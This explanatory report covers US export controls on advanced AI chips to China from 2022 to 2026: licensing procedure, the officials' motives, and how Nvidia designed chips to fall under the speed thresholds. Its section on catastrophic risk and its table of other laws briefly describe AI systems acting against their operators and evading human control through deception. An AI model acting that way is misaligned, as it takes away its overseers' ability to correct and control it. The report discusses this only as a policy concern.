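# US Export Controls on Advanced Chips and the Risk of AI Catastrophe, 2022–2026

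## What do chip export controls restrict, and what have chips to do with AI catastrophe?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). To ship one to a Chinese buyer, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Related rules cover the memory that sits beside the chips, the machines that make the chips and, since November 2026, Chinese customers' use of chips in foreign data centres. The controls are the strongest federal limit on any input to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The government justified the controls by military competition with China. People who worry about the danger from AI itself disagree on whether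 the controls reduced or increased it.

### How an export control works

Most American goods can go to most countries without a licence. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS maintains, set out the exceptions for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Their legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, restored the President's legislative authority to control such exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The Act also lets BIS skip the notice and public comment that most federal rules need, so chip rules can take effect on the day they are published, as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did.

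Some controls apply to the product. The regulations list sensitive items, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, and computers that contain them as 4A090. Speed thresholds determine which chips are classified as 3A090. BIS's *Part 742* sets out the reason for each control. For AI chips the reason is "regional stability", which means that exports to some destinations require a licence and others do not. China is in Country Group D:5, the regulations' name for countries under a US arms embargo.

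Other controls depend on who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people, and suppliers need a licence to send them items that might not otherwise require one. *Export Controls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, gives the test for listing as a reasonable belief that the party takes part in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS added 465 parties in 2023. The Chinese telecoms and chip company Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

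Since November 2023, the US has required a licence to export AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even for delivery to their operations in other countries. BIS later moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, then stopped enforcing the rule that had moved it, which left exporters unsure whether the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports BIS guidance confirming that it does.

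Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so these controls would achieve little if they covered only goods made in America. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or tools, which every leading chip factory uses. A chip can therefore need a US licence even if it has never been in the United States.

Whether an exporter gets a required licence depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses applications unless there is a strong reason to grant them. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits and on stated conditions. The policy also affects how many applications BIS receives, because firms seldom apply for licences they expect to be refused. For this reason, when BIS moved some chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications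 a year.

BIS has revised the chip rules about once a year:

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrites the test for which chips need a licence.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and new foreign direct product rules.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) summarises; in May it announces that it will not enforce it.
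- January 2026: BIS moves Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to case-by-case review for China.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access by Chinese companies and formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

### One sale, from order to decision

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders 10,000 H200 chips in March 2026 from Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the world's AI chips. The H200 falls under 3A090 and the buyer is in China, so Nvidia needs a licence. The H200 is slow enough to qualify for case-by-case review under the January rule, while Nvidia's faster chips still face a presumption of denial.

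The easier policy covers only shipments that start in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment there. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States before going to Shanghai. If the same company wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, however, it would face a presumption of denial, because the easier policy applies only to users located in China or Macau.

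Nvidia's application must include many certifications, several of which protect American customers. Nvidia must show that the sale will not delay any US order for its advanced chips, and that making the chips will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. The total processing power of H200s sent to China and Macau also may not exceed half that of the H200s Nvidia has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s in the United States, buyers in China and Macau could receive up to 300,000 in total.

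The remaining certifications concern the buyer. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the security of the building, and explain how the Shanghai company screens its own cloud customers. Nvidia must also list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The cloud company needs BIS's approval to pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users not disclosed in the application. Nvidia has to rely on its customer for much of this information. BIS has committed to checking the relevant parts routinely, using whatever methods it considers appropriate.

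BIS's *Part 750* gives the agency nine days after registering the application to approve it, announce that it intends to refuse, send it back or pass it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation, and a department that doesn't respond counts as having no objection. If they disagree, the case goes to successively higher levels of review.

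| Stage | Who decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS | 9 | – |
| Review by other departments | Each department makes a recommendation | 30 | – |
| Operating Committee | The chair, after hearing the departments | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | 11 | 5 |

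The periods add up to 90 days, the deadline for the government to decide the case or refer it to the President. Cases can take longer, because the days BIS spends waiting for the applicant's answers or checking on the buyer abroad don't count. If BIS plans to refuse, it must tell Nvidia why, and Nvidia has 20 days to respond. If BIS approves, the licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the date of issue, and BIS can revoke any licence without notice.

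The procedure has been looser in practice than on paper. Defense Department officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, saying the conditions were redundant or did not apply to the transaction. Staffing is also thin. BIS processed 37,943 licence applications for goods of all kinds in 2023, about 50% more than in 2013, but the branch that reviews them grew only from 217 positions in 2013 to 218 in 2024. BIS made 1,509 checks on foreign buyers in 2023, some before shipment and some after.

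### Why chips, and not data or algorithms

Developers make an AI model out of data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time, so a border officer can stop it from leaving the country. Data and algorithms are information, which is harder to stop because a researcher can email a training method abroad and still have it.

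*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) lists three properties that make compute easier to govern. It is detectable, because training a large model requires a physical site and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold chips. It is also quantifiable, because anyone who knows the hardware can count operations. The European Union uses such counts when it puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

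Each property has limits. In work that Ansari reviews, software identified AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but the data centres' operators were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator trying to hide training. Counting operations also gives only a rough measure of capability, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. But the computing power used in frontier training runs doubled about every six months over 13 years. At a similar pace, a stockpile of chips soon becomes outdated, and a developer who wants to keep up has to keep buying.

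Very few companies supply AI chips, whereas dozens of countries export oil. Nvidia designs most AI chips, with its American rival AMD some way behind. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced ones for both. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that feeds them data quickly and often limits how fast they can run a model. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. All of these companies are American or rely on American tools and parts, which gives the foreign direct product rule its force. Ansari warns that this concentration will not last indefinitely. If China built the whole supply chain at home, the controls would no longer reach it.

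The controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses the chips after they are sold, but Ansari points out that they provide no way to do this. One way round the controls is diversion, in which chips reach a forbidden buyer through smuggling, resale or front companies. Another is remote access, in which a Chinese developer rents chips in a third country over a network without importing any. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as an answer to remote access, three years after the licence requirement began to apply to Chinese companies abroad.

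### The danger, and how to judge a control against it

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance of mass harm, which could come about in three main ways. The most familiar is misuse, in which a person, group or state uses a capable model to do something like make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid. Compute limits who can train such a model and how many copies they can run, but it matters much less once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

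AI can also cause harm without a malicious user. In a loss of control, AI systems act against the intentions of the people who run them, and those people can no longer stop or correct them. Any laboratory with enough compute could build such a system, including laboratories in the United States, whose chip supply is not reduced by controls on sales to China.

The remaining route to catastrophe is war or accident driven by competition between governments. A government might put AI into its weapons or command systems before the technology is reliable because it believes its rival is about to do the same. It might even attack first to stop the rival from gaining a permanent lead.

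Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster and take less care for fear of being overtaken. This pressure can raise the danger along each of these routes. A laboratory that expects to lose its lead soon has a reason to cut short its safety tests, whether they check if a model gives weapons advice or if it obeys its operators.

Chip controls can both reduce and increase these risks. With fewer chips, a Chinese developer may reach a dangerous capability later or deploy it on a smaller scale. But it may also drop precautions to catch up, and its government may invest heavily in a domestic chip industry and lose interest in talks. American developers might use a longer lead to be more cautious or to move faster.

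The controls came out of a contest with China, but a control could raise or lower catastrophic risk whether it was adopted to win a competition or to improve safety. Motive and effect therefore need separate evidence. The evidence for motive is what officials wrote and said when they made the rules. Effect is harder to establish because it requires comparing what Chinese and American developers and their governments did under the controls with what they would probably have done without them.

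## Was fear of AI catastrophe a reason for the controls of October 2022?

Fear of AI catastrophe was not an official reason for the rule of 7 October 2022. BIS justified the rule by citing what China's armed forces, weapons laboratories and police could do with fast computers. The officials who designed the policy did believe that AI would become far more powerful as developers gave it more compute, a view few people outside AI laboratories shared at the time. But that belief does not imply a fear of catastrophe, and these officials say they feared that China would get powerful AI first.

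### The reasons on paper

In the rule's background section, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computers to make its military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar, jamming and signals intelligence. BIS wrote that China also used them to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS also objected to AI surveillance tools that the Chinese government used to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

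BIS gave the nuclear argument the most support. It cited a US intelligence assessment from April 2021 that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, and BIS noted that it had linked four of them to supercomputers used in nuclear explosive work.

Civilian companies in China also buy these chips. BIS justified cutting off their access by citing military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector. BIS argued that this policy made it hard to tell which goods would end up in military use. It described its targets as "high-end chips used in military applications" in its public announcement, quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022).

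The danger BIS described was Chinese AI that worked as intended. Its stated reasons did not mention the possibility that an AI system might deceive its operators or escape their control, and they expressed no worry about the American laboratories building the most capable models. The nuclear passages do describe a route to mass death, and a state that uses AI to build such weapons is a case of catastrophic misuse. But BIS could have made the same argument about any fast computer, since physicists simulated warheads on supercomputers decades before anyone trained a large language model.

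Three weeks earlier, President Biden's National Security Advisor had announced the principle behind the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies. It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones, in which he included the most advanced processors and memory. As an example of what export controls could achieve, he said that Russia had resorted to putting chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He mentioned AI only in passing, once in a list with microelectronics and quantum information systems and again when he described a proposed national research facility, and he did not mention accidents with AI or loss of control.

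Someone worried about AI could also want a large lead, because a developer far ahead of its rivals can slow down without being overtaken. Sullivan did not make that argument in 2022. By October 2024 he was also talking about risk, and presented a national strategy for "managing the risks of AI" as well as for using it (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). ChatGPT had come out between the two speeches, so the change may reflect the public mood as much as his own thinking.

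*New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022) is an interview with a trade lawyer and former BIS official, published four days after the rule came out. Wolf said that export controls since the Cold War had mostly covered items with an identifiable link to a weapon, such as a chip hardened against radiation. The new rule covered things several steps removed from a weapon. Modern weapons depend on advanced computing, which depends on advanced chips, which depend on special machines and the people who service them. Wolf had no doubt that the overwhelming majority of uses for the controlled items were commercial. When Schneider suggested that America might simply want a long-term economic edge, Wolf replied that nothing in the rule indicated that.

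Wolf represented many of the companies that the rule affected, so he had no obvious reason to describe it favorably. His reading shows that the military argument alone was enough to explain a ban on general-purpose chips, so an official could have supported the whole rule without any view on how powerful AI would become.

### Grounds for suspecting another motive

Some people suspect that officials had further reasons, partly because of where those officials had worked. Several came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University founded in 2019. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a history based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-authored reports at CSET that urged tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. By 2021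 all three had joined the Biden administration, along with CSET's head, Jason Matheny, and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had set up the commission, which recommended export controls in 2021. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called CSET and the commission the two most influential outside institutions on the policy.

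Much of CSET's money came from people who worry about AI catastrophe. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology and a critic of the controls, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that Open Philanthropy is a major donor to the centre. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. He is prominent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, interviewed CSET co-founder Helen Toner about why she and her colleagues had set up the centre and what jobs it offered.

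A foundation worried about AI funded a think tank, and people from the think tank went on to write the policy. The claim that this worry motivated them is an inference, and CSET's own research weakens it. Toner, by then CSET's interim executive director, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the centre's early work had focused on the machines that make chips. If China could not buy those machines, it would stay dependent on American chips, which she considered a solid strategic advantage. That argument is about leverage between states, and it depends on America continuing to sell chips to China, whereas the October rule cut off the best ones.

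The Wire China describes the CSET reports as covering both chips and machines, which doesn't quite match Toner's memory. In both accounts, the machines came first. Biden's staff were told during the presidential transition to work on chipmaking equipment, and they later extended the plan to AI chips.

Other think tanks have weaker links to the decision. In October 2022 a commenter on an effective altruist forum named CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) as the two leading think tanks that explicitly cared about existential risk from AI. That is one person's impression of CNAS, and The Wire China does not describe CNAS as having any part in the decision. RAND, a large research organisation, is connected through Matheny, who left the White House to run it in July 2022. But officials had settled on the policy by then, and The Wire China's history mentions RAND only as the employer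 of a researcher who commented on chip sales in 2025.

To explain how these connections shaped the policy, Triolo traces the controls to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting hardware. He writes that the idea first became popular among AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. He names the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an indirect influence, along with a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI whose contributors included Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In Triolo's account, a general concern with misuse "morphed into a focus on China" in 2021 and 2022, then merged with Washington's growing interest in choke points, the places in a supply chain where a few firms control something that everyone needs.

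The dates fit poorly with the claim that fear of AI catastrophe was a reason for the controls. China was already the target in 2020, when Trump's Commerce Department used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. Biden's staff also had China in mind when they began work during the transition. There is no sign that the same officials had earlier planned to restrict compute for everyone's safety. Much of Triolo's evidence about AI companies, including Anthropic's submissions in favour of chip controls, comes from 2024 and 2025, so it cannot explain a decision made in 2022.

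Triolo's claim about where officials got the idea of controlling compute is better supported. Even by his account, though, people worried about China chose the target, using an idea that came from people worried about AI. Triolo considers that change of target a mistake that damaged AI safety.

The controls themselves offer a better argument for an unstated motive. Toner pointed out that the early public case rested on military uses and human rights abuses, but astute observers soon noticed that a drone carries a small chip, not the large kind that fills a data centre, and that recognising faces or voices doesn't take an enormous cluster of computers. A ban on large numbers of the best chips did make sense, however, if the aim was to stop China from building very advanced AI systems.

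The published reasons only partly fit the controls. Nuclear simulation needs very large computers, and BIS wrote that it meant to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for uses contrary to American interests. Still, officials were probably more interested in advanced AI than their published reasons suggest. They could have wanted to keep China from building it because they feared China or because they feared AI itself.

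### What the officials say they believed

Buchanan and McGuire have both described what they were thinking, but they did so in 2025 and 2026, when AI had become a major political subject and they had good reason to present themselves as far-sighted. Their accounts therefore deserve some skepticism.

Both start from scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers increase compute, data and model size. Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he became convinced of this between 2018 and 2020. He particularly credited a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic. The release of OpenAI's GPT-3 that May gave him more evidence that large investments in compute brought results. That summer he published an article arguing that American policymakers should worry less about data and more about computing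 power. He then joined the White House, where, by his account, a small group held these convictions but could not yet prove them to anyone.

When asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, Buchanan said chip controls were a long-overdue policy "independent of AGI considerations". He said officials had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that everything they said was true.

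Buchanan was explaining why the policy made sense even to people who did not believe in AGI. He did not say that nobody in the group believed in it. He described the military uses as reasons that applied "before even considering really powerful AI systems", which suggests that the group did consider them. His account therefore supports the claim that officials acted on a private belief about very powerful AI, but not the claim that they were afraid of losing control of it.

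In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire said that some of his colleagues were completely sure the scaling laws would hold. He thought it a strong possibility but far from guaranteed. They could still agree on the policy because they expected it to be worthwhile either way. If AI turned out to be decisive, the United States would have protected its lead, and if it didn't, the country would still have kept useful chips from a military rival.

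When the host, Sebastian Mallaby, asked how they had ranked the risks from AI, McGuire talked about military power and other advantages that a country would want for itself but not for its rival. He said better AI would run an army's logistics, make better battlefield decisions than human commanders and pilot autonomous weapons. He also said that whoever had the better AI would have the advantage in cyberspace, and that being ahead would bring economic benefits.

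Mallaby then offered another reason, suggesting that people in AI companies had supported the controls because they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until no one can catch up with whoever started first. The head of one major laboratory had told him a few years earlier that it didn't matter if the controls leaked, because they only had to slow China down for three or four years. McGuire replied that officials had never tied the policy to an intelligence explosion. Even if some of them had, the laboratory head was describing a plan to win a race rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

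Mallaby asked McGuire why the administration had not treated the spread of dangerous AI to terrorists and rogue states as the main threat and recruited China to help contain it. McGuire said he and his colleagues had thought this through. They judged joint management with China "profoundly more risky" than a large American lead, and they did not expect Beijing to cooperate in good faith. So officials did discuss dangers from AI unrelated to Chinese power, but they worried more about a Chinese lead.

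Sullivan, who was senior to them both, gave a similar account in 2025 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said the "original impetus" for the controls was to avoid handing a serious competitor an input that it could use against America, and that generative AI later changed officials' thinking about which technologies to restrict. He said he took existential questions about AI seriously but found them "too imponderable at the moment" to focus on. If that was his view after four years in office and meetings with the heads of all the leading laboratories, he is unlikely to have acted on a stronger fear in 2022.

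The timing of the rule also suggests that the concern was China. The Wire China reports that officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. In August 2022, China sent warships and almost two hundred aircraft around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. One former official said the exercises "clarified" the need to move quickly, but denied that the controls were a response to them. Four people who knew of Biden's instruction said it was to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China.

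Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, thinks even the military motive was an illusion. He told The Wire China that the idea of stopping the Chinese military from using advanced AI was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He argued that the Chinese military would use AI whether or not it could buy a particular American chip, and that the controls were really about economic competition. Ball was not one of the officials who made the 2022 decision, and the limits of a policy are weak evidence of what officials intended. But if he is right, the motive was even further from fear of AI than a military one would have been.

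Toner thinks the question has no single answer. She said there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the controls. "China bad" was one of the few things people in Washington could agree on, so a policy that hurt China could win support from people who wanted different things. She described how the argument moved from military uses and human rights to advanced AI, and then, under the second Trump administration, to American companies' share of the chip market.

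The confusion was visible by November 2022, when CSET fellows Emily Weinstein and Tim Hwang appeared on ChinaTalk's *Export controls for AI* (2022) to discuss their paper on whether the government's goals for export controls were clear. The coalition was loose enough that one or two officials may well have hoped the controls would make AI safer, but the principal officials who have spoken about them don't give that as their reason.

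### How people worried about existential risk reacted

Most people who worked on AI risk and commented in public seem to have been surprised by the controls. One might expect them to have recognised a safety project if that had been the hidden purpose. A week after the rule came out, Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* what it would do to existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Clare had not expected rules so strong or so relevant to AI, and was struck by how little anyone had said about their effect on other global dangers.

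Clare did not conclude whether the controls would raise or lower risk overall. They might slow Chinese AI, or they might eventually produce a powerful Chinese industry entirely separate from America's. They might make war more likely by reducing trade, or less likely by delaying the moment when China overtook the United States. Clare also wondered how they would affect cooperation on pandemics and climate change.

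The replies were just as divided. The commenter aogara expected the controls to delay Chinese AI by a few years and approved because OpenAI and DeepMind at least invested in safety, while China "more or less does not care" about existential risk from AI. But aogara expected the controls to raise the chance of war and reduce US influence over how China developed AI. Another commenter, ofer, asked for evidence that Beijing cared less than Washington did, and quoted principles from a Beijing research institute that called for study of the risks of superintelligence. Geoffrey Miller thought that China would take the rule as a sign that it was in an arms race, which would encourage it to spend more. Wei Dai was mainly impressed that anyone in the US government had designed a policy so well.

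Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* that the administration "believes the hype about the transformative potential of AI". Clare thought this would sound familiar to readers of the forum. Charles He warned against reading too much into it, writing that nearly everyone in business and government believed AI was the future in some sense, and that concern about transformative AI, as AI risk researchers use the term, was very unlikely to have even partly motivated the rule.

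Later testimony suggests that both had a point. Allen was right that some officials expected far more from AI than the average executive did, and that they hadn't acted out of the forum users' concerns. A discussion among a few forum users can't settle what a small group in the White House privately thought, but it does show that the controls had no obvious base of support among people worried about AI, several of whom thought the policy might make things worse.

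### Measures that do name the danger

Several other measures reflect concern about AI risk more clearly than the controls do, because the danger appears in their text. The controls restrict compute, but that does not by itself show that they were adopted out of such concern.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. It covered models that might help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and models that might evade human control through deception. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which its preamble defines to include problems of control.

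California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It lists a model evading its developer's control as one possible cause. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, likewise requires large developers to plan for severe harm and report serious incidents.

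| Measure | Danger named in the text | Main demand | Developers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese military power, weapons and surveillance | A licence to sell advanced chips to China | Chinese |
| US executive order, 2023; revoked January 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI that evades human control | Reports on training and safety tests | American |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Systemic risks, including problems of control | Risk assessment and reduction | Any that supply the EU market |
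| California law, 2025 | Mass casualties or damage, including from AI that evades control | Published safety plans and incident reports | Large frontier developers |
| New York law, 2025 | Severe harm from frontier models | Safety plans and incident reports | Large frontier developers |

The chip controls are stronger than any of these measures in one respect, because they limit how much compute a developer can get. The other measures mostly require a developer to test, plan and report, but let it train as large a model as it likes. Limiting compute is closer to what many people worried about AI have asked for.

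But the controls restricted the wrong developers for that purpose. American laboratories were ahead in 2022, so anyone who mainly feared losing control of an AI system had most to fear from them. Someone with that fear could still support the controls, as aogara did in part, by arguing that American companies were more careful and should develop advanced AI first. Neither BIS nor Sullivan made that argument in 2022.

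The Biden administration treated AI safety as a separate matter from the chip controls. It opened talks with China on AI risk while the controls stayed in place. The Carnegie Endowment's history of US-China relations (2026) covers export controls in a chapter on technology competition and AI safety in another on guardrails. When the administration wanted to address AI that escapes human control, it said so openly in the executive order of 2023, a year after the chip rule, and imposed requirements on American companies.

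## How did the rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 decide which chips to block?

BIS sorts AI chips by figures from their makers' datasheets, mainly how fast they calculate. It could not sort them by military design because, as the trade lawyer Kevin Wolf told Schneider and Zhang in 2022, older rules already barred China from buying anything a manufacturer had designed or modified for military use, however simple. That left ordinary commercial chips, which look the same whoever buys them. BIS had to set a threshold for these chips, and Nvidia twice designed chips to fall just under it.

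### October 2022: speed and links

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of two thresholds. BIS set the speed threshold at 4,800. Exporters calculated a chip's score by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers it works on. Halving the bit length usually lets a chip do twice as many operations per second, so multiplying the two puts fast, less precise arithmetic on the same scale as slower, more precise arithmetic. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

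The other threshold was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) between a chip and other chips, not counting memory. Developers train a frontier model on thousands of chips at once, which must constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, expensive processors sit idle.

Both thresholds match the A100, which Nvidia had sold since 2020. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 GB/s. The thresholds came from an earlier order to Nvidia, which the October rule extended to the whole industry. In August 2022, Nvidia told investors that the government now required licences for the A100, the forthcoming H100 and any later chip that roughly matched the A100 in both processing speed and link speed.

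BIS also covered slower chips if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a machine that can do 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or twice that at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room 65 feet by 64 with a ten-foot ceiling. About 5,000 A100s would reach that speed.

A ban on chips would stop working if China could make its own, so the same rule also restricted chipmaking. The chipmaking restrictions covered Chinese factories that made processors at the "14-nanometre" generation or better, or comparably advanced memory. Suppliers needed a licence to send these factories anything under US export jurisdiction, even a basic part. BIS later said its product controls targeted "key gateway items", which Chinese firms needed but nobody in China made.

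The rule also required Americans to get a licence before shipping, or helping to ship, goods to these factories or servicing their machines, even if the goods were foreign and otherwise outside US rules. BIS based this on its power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction, arguing that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. It expected the whole rule to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, including 1,600 for chips and related computers but only five from this restriction on Americans. BIS seems to have expected Americans to stop this work rather than apply for licences.

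### The A800 and H800

Nvidia needed to keep a chip below only one of the two thresholds. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with the same speed but with links cut to 400 GB/s. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links, so a limit that customers could undo in software would not have been enough. Nvidia said that customers could not reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit. In 2023 it made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800, which was more than three times as fast as the A800.

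Slower links hurt training, but engineers can work around them. They can divide a model so that less data travels between chips, or keep the chips calculating while data is in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its technical report describes a lot of this kind of work. By October 2023, BIS had concluded that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to controlled ones.

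BIS made a mistake by requiring a chip to meet both thresholds before blocking it. It had reasonably included link capacity because links matter for large training runs, but a designer could avoid the controls by cutting a chip's link capacity by a third while keeping all of its speed.

### October 2023: total processing performance and density

In October 2023 BIS replaced the link test with a stricter definition of speed, called total processing performance (TPP), and a new measure called performance density. In its own document, BIS told one commenter that it had kept the link test, but the text of the new control doesn't contain it.

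Commenters had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". BIS settled on the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. AI models consist largely of these. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The A100 does 156 trillion multiply-accumulates a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its old score. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Exporters ignore the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. Nvidia advertises that this doubles the A100's speed on suitable data.

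Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a large one. Nvidia's L4, for example, does about 242 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 1,936, well under half that of an A100. But its area is only about 294 square millimetres, so its density is 6.6, higher than the A100's 6.0. Only area made with advanced transistors counts, so a designer can't lower the density by padding the chip with cheap, older silicon.

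BIS used the two measures to create two categories of data-centre chip:

| Category | Thresholds | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

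Chips for gaming and other consumer uses were exempt from the controls if their TPP was below 4,800. Above that, exporters only had to notify the US government. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 5,285. Within months, Nvidia had a version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) report that the rule also extended the presumption of denial from China to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. BIS feared that dealers in a further group of countries would pass chips on to China, so it required licences for sales there too, though it generally expected to approve them. The rule also introduced the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, after public reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. BIS added two Chinese chip designers and their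 subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, so that foreign factories would need a licence to make advanced chips for them.

### Why the H20 was legal

The next table applies the 2022 and 2023 tests to six Nvidia data-centre chips, including some launched after the tests came in. It uses Nvidia's published speeds and a chip area of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the others. The A100 is the 80-gigabyte version.

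| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Blocked | Blocked |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Allowed | Blocked |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Blocked | Blocked |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed | Blocked |
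| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Allowed | Allowed |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Blocked | Blocked |

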